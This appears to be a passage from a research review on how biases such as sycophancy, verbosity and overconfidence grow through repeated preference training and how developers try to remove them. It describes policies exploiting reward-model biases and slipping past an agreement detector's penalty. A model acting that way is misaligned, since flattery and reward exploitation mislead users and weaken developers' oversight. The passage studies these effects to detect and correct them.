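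The design makes it easier for a trait to grow than it would be with real users, who don't prefer the newest answer every time and may reject a trait once it becomes extreme. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate for this kind of growth but did not test it with DPO.

### Five rounds with new labels

Hahm and colleagues extended their experiment with a model whose better answers mentioned "AI" to five rounds, and GPT-4.1 provided new labels each time. After each round, they had the version with the highest win rate answer 2,560 new prompts and added the newly labelled pairs to the old ones. They trained a new reward model on all the pairs, then restarted PPO from the original model.

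In rounds 2 and 3, the share of answers with "AI" rose towards 100% about as fast as in round 1. It rose more slowly in round 4 and much more slowly in round 5. Hahm and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the pairs. By then, the best models mentioned "AI" in almost every answer, so the word appeared in both answers of most new pairs. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages and the size of the collection.

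| Round | Pairs | Both answers biased | Only the chosen answer biased | Number of such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 3.12% | 41.21% | 2,110 |
| 2 | 7,680 | 34.38% | 28.52% | 2,190 |
| 3 | 10,240 | 49.69% | 22.48% | 2,302 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 59.41% | 18.32% | 2,345 |
| 5 | 15,360 | 64.52% | 16.88% | 2,593 |

The counts complicate this explanation. The share of pairs that favoured the bias fell by more than half, but their number rose. There were about six pairs throughout in which only the rejected answer contained "AI", so in round 5 the answer containing "AI" was still preferred in more than 99% of the pairs where only one answer used the word. A share of 5% had been enough to amplify the bias in the researchers' one-round test, so 16.88% should have been enough here.

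The pairs with two biased answers may therefore also have taught the reward model to penalize overuse of the word "AI". GPT-4.1 usually preferred the version without the word when two answers were otherwise similar. If it also preferred the answer with fewer mentions when both contained the word, thousands of labels would have counted against overuse. Fresh labels would then have corrected an excess, as they can when raters like a trait only up to a point. This is a guess, because Hahm and colleagues did not report how often each answer repeated the word.

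Suppressing the bias slowed the rise in win rate against the starting model in round 5. Avoiding the word "AI" removed an easy way to improve answers. A model that could already write good answers without the word might not face this trade-off.

### Comparing the loops

The table sets the studies side by side. "Fresh data" means new human text or new labels after the first round.

| Experiment | Who selects | Criterion | Each round starts from | Rejected answers | Fresh data | Outcome |
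|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Nobody | None | Original model, according to Wang, Cai and colleagues | None | None; 10% old human articles in a variant | 53.7% to 67.6%; 41.9% in the variant |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues, SFT | Nobody | None | Previous or original model | None | New human prompts, no human answers | 55.9% to 71.4% (continued) or 64.9% (restarted) |
| Same study, DPO | Automatic score | Text quality | Previous or original model | Lower-quality answers | New human prompts | 63.1% to 61.3% (continued) or 62.5% (restarted) |
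| Roe and colleagues, SFT and documents | Nobody | None | Mostly the original model | None | None | Mostly persistence or decay |
| Same study, DPO | Fixed rule | Newer model wins | Previous or original model | Original model, or the model two rounds back | None | Growth if continued, mostly none if restarted |
| Hahm and colleagues, PPO | GPT-4.1 | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Original model | Lowest-ranked answers | New labels: 33% of pairs in round 2, 17% in round 5 | Towards 100% in rounds 1–3, suppressed by round 5 |

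Some of the disagreement comes from how studies define amplification. The right-leaning share in GPT-2 grew by 13.9 points after the first trained model, which would fall below Roe and colleagues' threshold of 15 points if their trait scores were on the same scale. They also count only rises from the fourth round onwards, so the Llama experiment on news, which stopped after three rounds, could not meet their definition.

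The origin of the bias matters too. GPT-2 produced far more right-leaning than left-leaning text before any fine-tuning, so training on its own output may have strengthened an existing tendency. Roe and colleagues gave their models traits that the original models rarely showed. A process that pulls models towards their usual behaviour could strengthen a bias they already had and weaken one that was added. Nobody has tested this by putting both kinds of bias through the same training loop.

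Selection explains why continued training had such different effects. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, continued training by imitation made little difference. When the newest model's responses were always preferred, continued training turned a barely detectable trait into an extreme one. When the labels were based on quality, which had no clear link to political leaning, continued DPO left the leaning roughly unchanged.

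Restarting each round from the original model protects against a strong bias only if a single round is too weak to produce one. In Hahm and colleagues' loop, PPO started from the original model in every round, but with β = 0.001 a single round could still raise the bias from 19% to 100%. Preference pairs kept from earlier rounds also carried the skew forward.

A single reinforcement learning run already contains many small rounds of training. In the GRPO experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the current model wrote eight answers to each of 16 prompts at every step, a fixed judge scored them from 1 to 5, and training continued from the updated model. After 1,000 steps, the difference in sycophancy between models trained on opposite values was only 2.95 points. Even over a long run, a bias can therefore grow slowly if biased answers score only slightly higher.

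Evidence on large models remains limited. Roe and colleagues ran SFT on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but used a 4-billion-parameter model for DPO. Hahm and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model for PPO, and Wang, Cai and colleagues left out repeated reinforcement learning because of the computing power it required.

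## What happens when developers try to remove a bias

Restarting from the original model or keeping old human data can slow a bias that builds up over rounds of training, and balanced examples can undo a learned political leaning. None of these changes the labels or the reward that favoured the bias. Developers can also address those sources by adding data, correcting the reward or building a more robust reward model. Each approach can reduce the bias it targets, but some have side effects that the usual tests don't detect.

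### Adding and reweighting data

If preference data favours answers with a certain trait too often, developers can add pairs in which the answer with that trait is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five traits they had tested in reward models, including length and vagueness. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the trait, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and paired the rewrite with the original chosen answer. They then fine-tuned reward models on these pairs and some ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

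The number of added pairs matters. Suppose lists win 65.5% of 1,000 pairs in which only one answer has a list. Adding 310 pairs in which the list loses lowers that share to 50%, but adding 1,000 lowers it to 33%.

Before the fine-tuning, the rates at which reward models and people chose the answer with the trait differed by 20.5 percentage points on average. Afterwards they differed by 10.0 points. The reward models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs before the fine-tuning and 32.5% after. This disagreement fell most for vagueness (by 22.8 points) and jargon (by 17.1 points), but by only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Scores on RewardBench barely changed.

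These increases follow from the design, because every added pair marks the response with the trait as worse, whether or not people dislike the trait. The reward models had already chosen lists as often as people did and flattery slightly less often, so the new pairs moved them away from human preferences on both. For sycophancy, that is a failure only if reward models should share the raters' taste for flattery.

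The added pairs also don't isolate the trait. The answer with the trait is a rewrite of one that had already lost its comparison, so it is probably worse in other ways too. The new data therefore link the trait to bad answers, whereas the old data linked it to good ones. Pairing two versions of the same answer that differ only in the trait would break the link between the trait and quality more cleanly. The experiments also tested only the reward model, so they don't show how a policy trained with it would behave.

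In repeated self-training, developers can instead choose which of the model's own outputs to keep. Wang, Cai and colleagues, who studied the loop with drifting users, proposed rejection sampling based on a reward, so that selection works against the bias. A simpler method is to give biased outputs less weight. If 71.4% of the outputs lean right, as in their Llama experiment after three rounds, giving those outputs a weight of 0.4 balances the data.

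Reweighting depends on the classifier that identifies the bias. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time for both leanings, and a developer weights the data so that the classifier's labels split evenly between left and right. 59% of the weighted data would still lean right. A developer who checked the result with the same classifier would measure an even split and miss the remaining bias.

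### The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising

Developers can also leave the data alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the average weight e^(r/β) of agreeing answers to that of corrections. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies those odds by e^(−λ/β). The two effects cancel when

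λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀).

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, agreement would fall without a penalty, so the penalty is zero. The penalty does not change the relative probabilities among agreeing answers or among corrections. The resulting policy is therefore the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model.

If every agreeing answer has a reward of 1 and every correction has a reward of 0, the penalty λ is 1 for any β, the same as the reward gap. In general, the two differ. In the earlier example with a few brilliant corrections, the gap was 0.85, but λ is 0.33 at β = 1 and 0 at β = 0.5. Subtracting the full gap at β = 1 would lower agreement from 20% to 13%.

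The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that was sycophantic before training stays that way. Calculating λ for every prompt is also impractical, so Shapira and colleagues describe using one λ for all prompts that contain a false belief, which holds agreement steady only on average. Suppose the reference model agrees half the time on two equally common kinds of prompt, with reward gaps of 1 and 0. At β = 1, a shared penalty of 0.5 keeps the average at 50%, but agreement rises to 62% on the first kind and falls to 38% on the second.

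The main practical difficulty is recognising agreement. A judge model, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity could do it, but users often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and training can exploit the detector's mistakes by favouring agreeing answers that escape the penalty. Suppose the detector misses one in five agreeing answers, the rewards are again 1 for agreeing and 0 for not agreeing, and the penalty is 1. If 20% of the reference model's answers agree, training raises agreement to 25% at β = 1 and to 99.9% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the detector would flag only about one answer in 5,000.

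Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. It is still unknown whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### Editing the reward model

Some corrections change how an existing reward model calculates its scores. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons whose activity tracked any of five features: length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the wording of the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scored an answer, they fixed these neurons at their median values, so their activity was the same for every answer. The edit affected less than 2% of the neurons.

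The effects on benchmarks were small. The accuracy of FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, rose from 77.9% to 78.0% on pairs in which the shorter answer was better and fell from 75.6% to 74.9% on pairs in which the answer with fewer paragraph breaks was better.

The researchers then used the edited model to label preference pairs and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them with DPO. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 39.5%, compared with 37.8% after training on the unedited model's labels. Answers averaged 2,345 characters, barely fewer than the 2,368 with the unedited model's labels and well above the 1,968 before training. The edit therefore seems to have improved the labels without removing much of the length bias. A simple length penalty produced a higher length-adjusted win rate, 44.0%, and shorter answers, averaging 1,881 characters, but it lowered the unadjusted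 win rate.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last step, in which the reward model multiplies its internal representation of an answer by a list of weights w. They first train an encoder to detect attributes such as length, confidence, formatting and sycophancy in that representation. For each attribute they find the direction C in which the representation tends to move as the attribute increases, then change the weights to

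w_new = w − s × (w·C / C·C) × C.

With s = 1, the reward no longer covaries with the detected attribute on the data used to find C. The researchers choose s separately for each attribute and limit how much the edit may reduce accuracy. The method can rank the edits for a new dataset without preference labels, based on how strongly the scores depend on each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores.

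Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of Chatbot Arena pairs built around conflicts of style, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. Such gains can be misleading, because a reward model can do well on hard pairs simply by scoring polished answers lower. When Shinoda and colleagues tested a length correction by Huang and colleagues, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the more polished answer is the worse one. Its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy part, where the polished answer is better, and its overall accuracy did not change.

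Tests on policies are better evidence. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, one using the original version of a Mistral-based reward model and the other using the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the two models' answers.

| Model | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
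| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edited reward made both models less verbose and less sycophantic than the original reward did, without lowering their judged quality. The Qwen model still became slightly more verbose than it was before training. Editing had improved this reward model more than the others, on average across the three benchmarks, so the others might show smaller effects.

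### Reward models designed to be robust

Hahm and colleagues tested three robust reward models on their model whose better answers mentioned "AI". WARM averages the weights of several reward models. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer the reward model can use, which makes it more likely to discard irrelevant details. RRM adds pairs in which an answer written for a different prompt always loses, which teaches the reward model that a general feature such as formatting is not enough to win.

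The bias rate still reached 1.0 with WARM, which averages several reward models. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the models, but these had all learned the preference for "AI" from the same skewed pairs. The bias rate peaked at 0.59 with InfoRM and 0.67 with RRM, about three times the starting rate of 0.194, and both gave smaller gains in quality.

This trade-off is to be expected when the biased answers really are better, as they were in this model. With a reward that limits use of the word "AI", the model loses some of those answers unless it learns to write equally good ones without the word.

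### When one bias replaces another

Most of these studies measure some overall score and the bias they set out to remove. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) looked at what else changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on rewards from a Skywork model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each version with four random seeds.

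| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the probability that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

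Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A correction makes the reward depend less on one bias, and optimisation then pushes the model towards another. Here, a length penalty discourages caveats because they take up words, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident. This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the much larger fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also give the model less room to work towards a fact. Shortening the answers another way, such as with an instruction, would help to separate these causes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the penalty had worked.

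Length is also connected with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement, although it had no detectable effect of this kind in the GRPO experiment.

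### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but such a test can miss problems. Suppose a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of extra length and another point for each standard deviation of extra confidence, though neither trait affects quality. If the traits are normally distributed in the reference model's answers, the ideal policy changes the average of each trait by that trait's covariance with the reward, divided by β.

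When β = 1 and the reference model's long answers are no more or less confident than its short ones, training raises average length and average confidence by 1 each. If developers correct the length bias by removing length from the reward, training no longer changes average length but still raises average confidence by 1.

Another reference model might tend to hedge its long answers, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence. Under the original reward, both traits rise by only 0.5, because rewarding length also encourages hedging. Removing the length reward makes the trained model more confident, with confidence rising by the full 1, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

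Tests on a fixed set of answers give identical results in both cases, because the reward model, the correction and the answers are the same. The score no longer depends on length, and its dependence on confidence has not changed. The two cases differ in the reference model, which the tests never use.

Adding accuracy, which does matter for quality, gives four possible outcomes. The table assumes that the reward also adds one point for each standard deviation of accuracy and that accuracy is unrelated to confidence. Changes are measured from the policy trained before the correction to the one trained after it.

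| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement with a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no score calculated from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish the four outcomes, even if it includes every answer's true quality. They also prove that developers can distinguish them by measuring quality and the other biases in the policies trained before and after the correction. The second proof is short because those measurements define the outcomes. It covers only the biases on the developer's list, so a new bias outside that list can still go unnoticed.

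The first result holds only if the fixed answers come from somewhere other than the reference model, as they do in standard benchmarks. Developers could instead sample answers from their own reference model and weight each one by e^(r/β) to predict the ideal policy's averages. With a small β, a few top-scoring answers would dominate the estimate, so a training run is a safer test.

There is evidence that benchmark scores mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. They also retested Huang and colleagues' length correction on five reward models with best-of-N. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the answers. But best-of-N chooses between answers to the same prompt, and in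 that comparison the correction made the four strongest reward models favour shorter answers. For three of them, this preference was stronger than the original length bias. The length-adjusted win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others.

### Which methods pass a stricter test

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only in the new tests. Lamparth and Fein had helped to develop one of those two. Another 12 improved the quality of a policy's answers, but too little was reported about other biases to rule out that one had replaced the original. For the remaining 13, the change in the policy's quality was not measured. The policy's confidence was not measured for any of the 30, and none had the evidence needed to certify a clean removal.

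They recommend running every corrected reward model through best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run, with at least two reference models from different families. Developers should report the change in quality and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report whether the correction changed the overall size of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β. If quality falls, applying the correction at partial strength can show whether it was too strong or removed something useful.

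| Method | Test on a policy | Quality measure | Biases measured in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | None | None | None |
| No-amplification penalty | None | None | None |
| Neuron-level editing | DPO, two models | Win rate, MT-Bench | Length |
| BiasReducer | Best-of-N and GRPO, two models | Judge model | Length, verbosity, sycophancy |
| WARM, InfoRM and RRM | PPO | Win rate | Mentions of "AI" |

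BiasReducer comes closest. It also avoids the problem of reward size, which doesn't affect best-of-N or GRPO. But its main results don't include the policy's confidence or factual accuracy, both of which got worse under the length penalty. Confidence is one of the attributes the method can edit, so the researchers can already detect it in a reward model. They would still need to measure it in the trained policy's answers, along with accuracy on open questions.
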